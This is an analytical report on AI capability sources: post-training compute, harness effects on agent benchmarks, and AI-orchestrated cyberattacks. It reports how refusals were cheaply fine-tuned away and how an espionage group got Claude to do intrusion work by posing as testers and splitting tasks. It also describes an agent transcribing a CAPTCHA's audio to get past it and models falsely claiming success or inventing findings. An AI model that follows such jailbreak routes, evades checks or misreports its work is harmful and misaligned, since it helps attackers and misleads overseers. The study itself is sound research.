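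R1 was largely a combination of known parts. Its reinforcement learning algorithm was a 2024 simplification of one from 2017, step-by-step reasoning had been standard since 2022, and automatic answer checking was older still. DeepSeek's own contribution was to show that the combination worked at large scale without worked examples. R1 comes close to passing the test of whether a competent team could have built it with public methods, especially since OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the goal was achievable.

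The case of o1 itself is less clear. Epoch AI calls it the product of "a major algorithmic innovation", but how it was trained is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much came from a new method and how much from continued work on old ones. DeepSeek still had a model with similar scores about four months later. Reasoning models thus count against the novelty claim for the first company to build one, but mostly support it for the companies that followed.

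### From a small addition to a large part of the budget

Before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its illustrative example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new post-training techniques, the developer could reach the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

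Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at coding and search. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was still growing, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5.

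Post-training budgets grew quickly from this low base. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, says o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. That is an outside claim, but it fits press coverage of the next model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* dates OpenAI's return to large-scale pre-training to April 2026. Epoch AI had predicted such a return, because a tenfold increase in post-training adds little to the total training budget only while post-training is a small part of it.

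Composer 2.5 is a clearer case, because Cursor confirms that it built the model on the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2. The newer model had 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. On a harder version of Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 52.2% and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. Moonshot's pre-training can't explain the difference, because both models inherited all of it.

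Cursor says that it used 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 for additional training. That is 5.7 times the compute Moonshot used to train the original model, far above the one-third at which European Union guidelines start to treat a company that modifies a model as its provider. Some of the additional training was on further text, so reinforcement learning's share is below 85%.

Companies that pay for their own pre-training can spend more on it than on reinforcement learning. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro in 2026. The model has 42 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. At the H800 prices used earlier for Kimi K2.5, pre-training would have cost between $9 million and $42 million.

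| Model | Stages counted | Size relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.3% of compute |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% of compute |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 6–29% of cost |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | All training that Cursor added | about 570% of compute |

Xiaomi's spending on reinforcement learning substantially improved both models. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the Pro model rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, finishing above the Pro model's starting score. The training tasks included cybersecurity, and scores on Xiaomi's own cyber test also rose, so at least one gain was in an ability that concerns safety regulators.

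It is uncertain how far post-training's share of compute will keep growing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles, and compared many ways of dividing the compute. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds in a simplified mathematical model that the best post-training share rises at first and then falls, while pre-training always gets the largest share. Both results are far from the scale of a trillion-parameter model, and neither supports the idea that post-training's share will rise steadily until it takes all the compute.

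### Does post-training create ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it reliably use those it already has after pre-training. Much of the debate concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model has become more consistent without extending the range of problems it can solve.

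According to Shen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that base models, given enough attempts, matched or beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. But about a quarter of its individual attempts were already correct, so these problems were not far beyond its ability, and the result is little evidence about hard ones.

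Very small interventions can have much the same effect as reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that setting the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring the model close to its trained counterpart, apparently because text that opens that way in the training data tends to contain careful reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to match OpenAI's o1-preview. The paper's conclusion that pre-training sets the true ceiling on performance goes further than this evidence, since other abilities may not be latent just because one was.

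In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests the idea of a simple opening cue on difficult competition problems and attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

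*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers well, while the studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks with little coverage. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a similar view is the current consensus.

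This also fits how the training works. A problem that the model never solves provides no signal, so a single step can't create an ability from nothing. But a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts can become common, and the model may then be able to solve problems that build on it. Long training could therefore take the model well beyond its initial abilities, even if each step only reinforces things it has already done. Most of the evidence for the "bringing out" view comes from short runs on small models, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* itself found a modest real gain after 2,000 additional steps.

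Training that makes a model more reliable can make it more dangerous even if it teaches the model no new skills, because reliability is a large part of being able to do long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The weaker model might have been enough for someone who can check results and retry without risk, but not for an intruder whose failed attempts set off alarms.

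The distinction does matter for testing. If an ability is latent, inspectors may be able to find it before post-training by sampling many answers or fine-tuning the model themselves. An ability that emerges only after long practice at the edge of the model's competence is much harder to find in advance. The timing claim is therefore strongest for extended reinforcement learning, such as Cursor and Xiaomi now do. It is weaker for fine-tuning that takes little compute, where most of the ability probably came from the large run.

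### Fine-tuning for harm

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can continue the training, including people who want to make the model dangerous. Removing a model's refusals is easy and cheap because the model doesn't have to learn anything difficult. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat with a single graphics chip and less than $200.

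Adding dangerous ability is harder. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. The test was more informative than an ordinary safety check because it examined what a determined user could turn the model into. But the result applies to one base model and the training methods of the time, and base models and training methods have since improved.

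The tools for further training have also become easier to get. Xiaomi published training environments and software for reinforcement learning on agent tasks along with its MiMo report. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a public reasoning project that cost about $4,500. That is enough to train a small model further but not to pay for a run on Xiaomi's scale. However, a user who starts from strong open weights doesn't have to pay for the most expensive part of training.

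Some developers now leave time for testing before they release a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that customers could at first fine-tune only through the company's own service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own service, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

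## What the software around a model adds

Pre-training and post-training change a model's weights. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and improve the harness, which is the software around the model. Researchers disagree about how much ability this adds. In one 2026 experiment, scores varied almost eight times as much between harnesses as between models, but in several other experiments the model mattered far more than the harness.

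### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes when a date is missing. The model can only read and write text, so the software around it, called the harness, does everything else.

The harness starts by building the context, the text the model will read, which contains standing instructions, tool descriptions and the programmer's request. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions at 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source product OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line.

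The model then writes a tool call, such as a search for the function that reads dates. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write the next tool call. The model keeps no state between steps, so the harness must resend the history each time.

On a long task, the history can grow longer than the model can read at once, so many harnesses compress it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the harness cut 1,450 messages, about 834,000 tokens, to three messages totaling 7,800 tokens. The summary kept the location of the work, the scores so far, the rejected approaches and the point to resume from.

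The agent may also delegate work to a subagent, which is a separate run of a model with a fresh history, a narrow job and a limited set of tools. A subagent might read forty files to find out where dates enter the program, then report back in a paragraph, which keeps the text of those files out of the main history. Finally, the harness can have the agent check its work and try again. The harness might run the program's tests, send any failures back to the agent, and restore an earlier version if a change made things worse.

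The way a harness reports failure can determine whether a model completes a task. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared two runs in which Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, had to move a text box in an image. Both times, its script left the image editor waiting for input that never came. A harness called PI sets no default time limit on commands, so that run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline and failed. Another harness, openJiuwen, stopped waiting after five minutes and reported a timeout, which gave the model a chance to use what it already knew about image editing. The model worked out that its script lacked a command to quit, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes.

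Harness text can also change a system's tendencies. In another task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines. Under three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two of the runs ended there. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically sends a message to continue the original task when work stops without a completion marker. After two such messages, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed. The benchmark gave that run full marks and gave the other two zero.

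### Why a loop can extend a fixed model

It isn't obvious why such a simple loop should help a model that can already reason well. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, offer a mathematical reason. Their example is deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to say whether a street leads directly from one given point to another, and the harness does the search:

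1. It puts the starting point on a list.
2. It takes a point off the list and asks the model, for each other point, whether a street leads there.
3. It adds any points it hasn't seen before to the list.
4. It stops when it reaches the destination or the list is empty.

With N points, this takes at most N² questions and roughly N bits of memory. A map of 1,000 points might need a million questions, each trivial to answer.

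A transformer that has to answer from the whole map at once has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute the answer. Under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, and complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no such transformer can answer correctly for every map, even if it writes out intermediate steps first, as long as the length of those steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

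That last condition limits how far the theorem applies to current models. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20, so the theorem covers working that is some fixed multiple of 20 tokens long. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and longer working adds computational power. In one of Gai and colleagues' experiments, small models worked on arithmetic problems that took 20 steps. A model trained to write out 19 of the steps did as well alone as in a harness, but those trained on much shorter working fell far behind.

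They also tested whether training could move a harness's benefit into the weights. They put Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in a harness that generated 64 solutions to a competition mathematics problem and merged them four at a time, using 85 calls in all. The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the harness. After training on transcripts of such runs, it solved only about 36% in a single pass. Training more of its weights made little difference, but using a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, so a harness can to some extent substitute for a larger model.

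### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest harness effects in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models twice in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The minimal harness kept the full history, showed the model raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools, explained errors and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

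| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| **Variance across harnesses** | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's mean score is 58.17, so:

variance = [(52.5 − 58.17)² + (56.5 − 58.17)² + (65.5 − 58.17)²] ÷ 3 = 29.56

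The average variance across harnesses is (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) ÷ 3 = 18.48, and the average variance across models is (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) ÷ 3 = 2.37. The average across harnesses is therefore about 7.8 times the average across models.

Squaring makes the difference look larger than it is. The corresponding standard deviations are 4.3 and 1.5 percentage points, a ratio of 2.8. The choice of models also matters a great deal, because Zhang and colleagues picked three that scored 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on a public coding leaderboard, which made a small variance across models almost certain. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. If the three models had been evenly spaced over a range of 10.5 points, the variances would have been about equal.

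The minimal harness also raises the ratio, which falls to between 3.3 and 4.5 without it, depending on whether one divides by the number of scores or by one less. Every run had a limit of 50 steps, and agents in the minimal harness often used all of them. Liu and Han saw agents with one DeepSeek model take more than 100 steps on the hardest tasks in the same benchmark, so a looser limit might have helped the minimal harness most.

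The harness still has a real effect, since all three models improved with each better one in both runs. GPT-5.4 also cost a third less to run in the full harness than in the minimal one. The evidence that harnesses change the ranking of models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one task in one run.

### Comparing finished products

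Most users choose between harnesses that already work well. In February 2026 METR, which measures what AI agents can do, tested whether two popular products beat its own simpler harnesses. METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one.

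METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests run them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex ended some runs by offering further help, though no user was present. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit, which METR suspected was too low, barely changed the result.

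Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most comparisons lack. They tested seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run with nothing changed gave a different outcome on 13% of tasks at the median. Switching harnesses also changed 13% of outcomes, and switching models changed 26%. Averaged over the models, no harness was better than another.

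The harnesses did differ when paired with individual models. With one Qwen model on 445 easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a long response hit the length limit. It failed 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

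The harness often affects cost more than ability. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

Web access can also make agents look more capable in these tests than they are. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

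### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, across ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, its advantage was small for the weakest, larger in the middle of the range and almost gone for the strongest, where the two harnesses' scores were 34.3% and 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that very weak models can't use a complex harness reliably, while strong ones can fix many bugs without one.

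They found a similar narrowing in older results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. This could be a ceiling effect, since a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a harness to fix. One way to correct for that is to divide each gain by the share of tasks that the model failed in mini-SWE-agent:

| Harness | Gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain with Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 points (20% of failures) | 4.1 points (12% of failures) |
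| OpenHands | 13.6 points (29%) | 5.5 points (16%) |
| Entry listed as "Tools" | 10.4 points (22%) | 7.5 points (21%) |

A ceiling effect explains nearly all of the narrowing for the "Tools" entry but only part of it for SWE-agent and OpenHands, where the corrected advantage still falls by more than 40%. These results come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment.

The two harnesses' DeepSeek scores met at about 34%, which looks far below the highest achievable score, even though faulty tasks lower that maximum. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and cite an OpenAI estimate that about 30% were broken. Even if nobody could solve any of that 30%, the maximum would be near 70%, about twice the harnesses' score.

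In some newer results, scores are too close to the maximum to show much difference between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93 to 95% in all three harnesses on Liu and Han's easier tasks. On their 45 hard tasks, it passed 36 to 38, depending on the harness and the run. No harness showed an advantage on the hard tasks, although the seven to nine failures left some room for one.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on open-ended tasks. In ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an entire program by studying how a finished copy behaves, only the strongest models consistently gained from a complex harness. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 52.3% in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 45.1% to 52.8%.

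They added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out where such gains come from. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for the Qwen model. Subagents with jobs specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's, added 5.9. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design, lowered the score. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries lost requirements that the agent needed later.

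Together, the parts recovered about four-fifths of Claude Code's advantage over mini-SWE-agent. None of them is a new kind of technique, so a competent team could get most of the gain by combining familiar ones. This supports the novelty claim, at least for harness work.

When copying one program in mini-SWE-agent, the Qwen model ran the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the added parts, it made 43 better-chosen runs, and its copy passed 68%.

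Hu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have inflated these gains. Liu and Han found that turning reasoning off in one small Qwen model lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, while its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose slightly. A fuller harness may therefore provide some of the planning that would otherwise come from the model's reasoning.

However, large differences remain even when current frontier models use reasoning. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. They counted only one run per task, but these gaps are too large for variation between runs alone to explain.

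### Why the experiments disagree

The range of models tested explains much of the disagreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in four configurable harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4. Applying Zhang's formula to their scores gives an average variance of 328 across models and 39 across harnesses, a ratio of 8.4. Without the two weakest models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ratio drops to 1.7 on the same tasks and harnesses.

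Other experiments fit this pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including some very small ones, on 54 benchmarks and found that the model mattered much more than the harness. Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models in three harnesses and found that results varied much more between tasks than between models or harnesses. By contrast, *DeltaScience* (2026) found that on scientific problems, one change of harness helped about twice as much as either of two changes of model.

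| Experiment | Models | Effect of changing the harness | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of nearly equal strength | 8.5–13 points | 2.5–5 points |
| *DeltaScience* | One model and two alternatives | 11 points | 5.1–6 points |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | Seven, from small to frontier | 13% of outcomes, as in a rerun | 26% of outcomes |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | Five, averaging from 7% to 54% | Variance of 39 | Variance of 328 |
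| Shi and colleagues | Eight, from small to frontier | Range of 8.7 points | Range of 45.1 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Three open-weight models | 0.3% of variance | 2.7% of variance |

The gain also depends on the starting harness. GLM-5.1 gained 13 points in Zhang's experiment, which began with a deliberately poor harness. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of multilingual office work, the same model scored between 0.781 and 0.790 out of 1 in four finished harnesses. The tasks were different, but the size of the contrast suggests that reaching a competent harness adds much more than choosing among competent ones. None of these experiments measures the full value of having a harness, because a model without one can't open a file or run a test.

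Some pairings of model and harness still work unusually well or badly. In the same office tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. An average over harnesses hides such differences. A user who wants a capable agent, whether for good or harmful purposes, can try several harnesses and keep the best. A test in a single harness may therefore understate what a model can do, which is a problem for official tests of dangerous abilities.

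Bug-fixing in finished products is the best-studied case, and the model clearly matters more than the harness there unless the models are nearly equal. There is less evidence on long, open-ended work, but it suggests that the harness matters more than it does in bug-fixing. Some harness problems, such as a missing time limit, are also much easier to fix than a better model is to train.

### Harnesses that improve automatically

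AI agents can now do some of this engineering. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes the usual loop. An agent attempts a set of tasks, then another model studies the records of what went wrong and edits the harness. The loop keeps edits that improve the results, and the weights of the agent's model never change.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the coding agent, the debugger and the editor of the harness. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The same tasks had guided the edits, so the harness may have overfitted, picking up tricks that work only on those tasks.

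Newer methods try to prevent this. HarnessCompass restricts which parts of the harness the model may edit, to keep changes general. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and keeps only advice that also helps elsewhere. It reports further gains for already strong agents, using 300 recorded attempts from outside the test benchmarks.

Continued work on a mature harness may add very little. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model, while nearly doubling token use. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and its score on the 45 hard problems was within one task of its score in the current version. Automated improvement therefore seems most useful for new kinds of work, where nobody has yet built a good harness.

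### When the model trains inside the harness

All of these comparisons treat the model and harness as separate parts, but developers increasingly train the two together, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Reinforcement learning for an agent needs a harness to carry out the model's actions, and the model adapts to that harness's tools, instructions and error messages. *HarnessBandit* (2026) points out that the same task produces different sequences of actions and results when the harness changes, so what a model learns in one harness may not transfer to another.

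*DCAS* (2026) tested this with four open models that other developers had fine-tuned for coding. On SWE-bench Verified, each did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained in, while their base models varied less. One model scored only 8.4% in OpenCode because the harness couldn't parse the format of its tool calls, a failure that has little to do with programming ability.

How much further training improves a model's score can depend on the harness, which makes it hard to assign credit. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares a coding model called KAT-Coder with the Qwen model it was trained from. The further training raised the score by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the harness in which KAT-Coder's developer reports results, but lowered it by 0.4 points in OpenHands.

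Statisticians call this an interaction, an effect that belongs to the combination and not to either part. It appears in both of the averages that Zhang and colleagues compare:

variance across harnesses: 18.48 = 16.67 (harness) + 1.81 (interaction)

variance across models: 2.37 = 0.56 (model) + 1.81 (interaction)

Three-quarters of the variance across models therefore reflects the interaction between model and harness, plus some random variation between runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts the interaction as part of the harness's share. Attributing it to the model would be just as reasonable, particularly if the model's training created it.

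Training doesn't have to tie a model to one harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carry over well between harnesses, and Liu and Han's larger test supports this, with differences of no more than about 3 points across them. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a small model with several variants of a harness. The model outperformed the alternatives in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it scored lower there than in its original harness.

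A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its models. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra didn't get its highest score in Codex on any of the three benchmarks that Li, Zhou and colleagues used.

Joint training doesn't affect the timing claim, since both the training and the harness work come after the large run. But it makes the model and the harness harder to regulate separately. An inspector who tests the model in a harness it wasn't trained with may miss abilities that the product has, and swapping the harness later could reveal or suppress those abilities.

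### Will better models make harnesses unnecessary?

Several results suggest that strong models need less help from the software around them. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and Claude Opus 5 still solved about as many hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, the harness with no default time limits, partly because the model usually set its own limits. It scored 8 points higher in PI than in DeepSeek's harness, at less than a quarter of the cost.

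Training can also move a harness's functions into the weights. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this for planning, tool use, checking and error recovery. Gai's experiments suggest the same, since larger models and longer reasoning closed the gap that the harness had opened.

Zhang and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model receives only the information its harness passes to it, so a better model may make fewer mistakes but can't respond to one that the harness never reports. The run that waited 40 minutes for an image editor is a good example. They also point out that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned the components of Claude Code instead of removing them. This is weaker evidence, because products can grow more complex without becoming more capable.

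A better argument for their side is that users give stronger models longer, less defined work, and on Hu's open-ended tasks the strongest models were the ones that benefited from a complex harness.

But a harness can't make up for a model's poor judgment. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness, which prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. In 35 of them, the model reported at the end that everything had passed. One task required it to reproduce a game console's video output exactly. It rechecked its work with the same faulty comparison as before and declared the output perfect, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

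As models improve, harnesses will probably do less to guide their reasoning, because to-do lists, planning prompts and reminders to check work make up for weaknesses that training can reduce. But even a perfect model would need software to carry out every action, such as running commands, storing files and connecting to other computers, and the harness would still determine what the model could reach.

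## Cyberattack ability: the model, the tools and the operator

Most of the measurements so far concern text prediction, exam questions and bug-fixing. The evidence about danger is more direct for hacking, because companies and governments have investigated real attacks that used AI, and several groups have tested models on simulated ones. The real attacks show which combinations of model, software and people were enough to do harm, while the tests come closer to showing what each part added.

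### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

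The group built its own harness around Claude Code. The software divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate runs of the model, kept track of the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, the model worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

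The tools were mostly open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks. Anthropic found that the group's own development "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities" and concluded that cyber ability increasingly comes from combining widely available tools.

This finding strongly supports the novelty claim, but it describes the software that the attackers wrote, not the model that the software relied on. Network scanners and password crackers had been free to download for years. A model that could operate them for hours was newer, and Anthropic had produced it through large training runs and its own research. In an earlier campaign that Anthropic identified in June, people still directed the work closely. The September attackers benefited from other people's research without needing to do any themselves.

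The harness also helped the group get around Claude's training to refuse such work. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defenses, and each small job looked harmless on its own. This part of the engineering led Claude to carry out requests it would otherwise have refused, but did not make it more capable.

*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, treats the campaign as confirming what many practitioners had expected. Irregular thinks a general-purpose model with ordinary tools and the right harness can do much of an attacker's work. Other experts were more skeptical. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other investigators look for the same attack. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos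 Group, doubted that attackers were getting so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else.

The investigators inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and they could see only the activity that passed through Claude. The figure measures the quantity of work, but humans spent their few minutes on the most important decisions. It also appears to exclude the work of building the harness.

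Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How the method spread

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted this way of working. Some groups built their own harnesses, while others downloaded public ones such as PentAGI, which provides much of the same structure. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026.

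| Attacker | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | It targeted more than 20 organizations, and its agents rebuilt its malware when security products recognized it |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | One of them reached the data of about 200 organizations by breaching a software company that served them all |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | It targeted about 50 organizations and ran a continuous search for new software flaws |
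| One French-speaking activist | This person got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, using stolen access to Claude |

The activist's success rate of one in three looks better than the 2025 espionage group's, although the activist may have chosen easier targets. A single person could now run a campaign that Anthropic judges would have needed a team a year earlier.

According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. Yet two of the attackers found flaws that nobody had documented. The Chinese-speaking group found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The activist used another to break into at least four websites. These discoveries are compatible with Anthropic's claim, because a known search method can find an unknown flaw. But they make the claim less reassuring, since defenders can't prepare a specific repair for a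 flaw they haven't heard of.

None of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking, but one group clearly wanted a better model than it had. This Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to get access to an unreleased Claude model, which it failed to do. The group already had a working harness and stolen access to current models, so it must have thought a better model would be worth the effort.

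Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly reduces the effort an attack takes, so attackers can go after targets that were not previously worth it. The cases were the most notable ones that Anthropic caught on its own service, so they don't show how common each kind of attack is.

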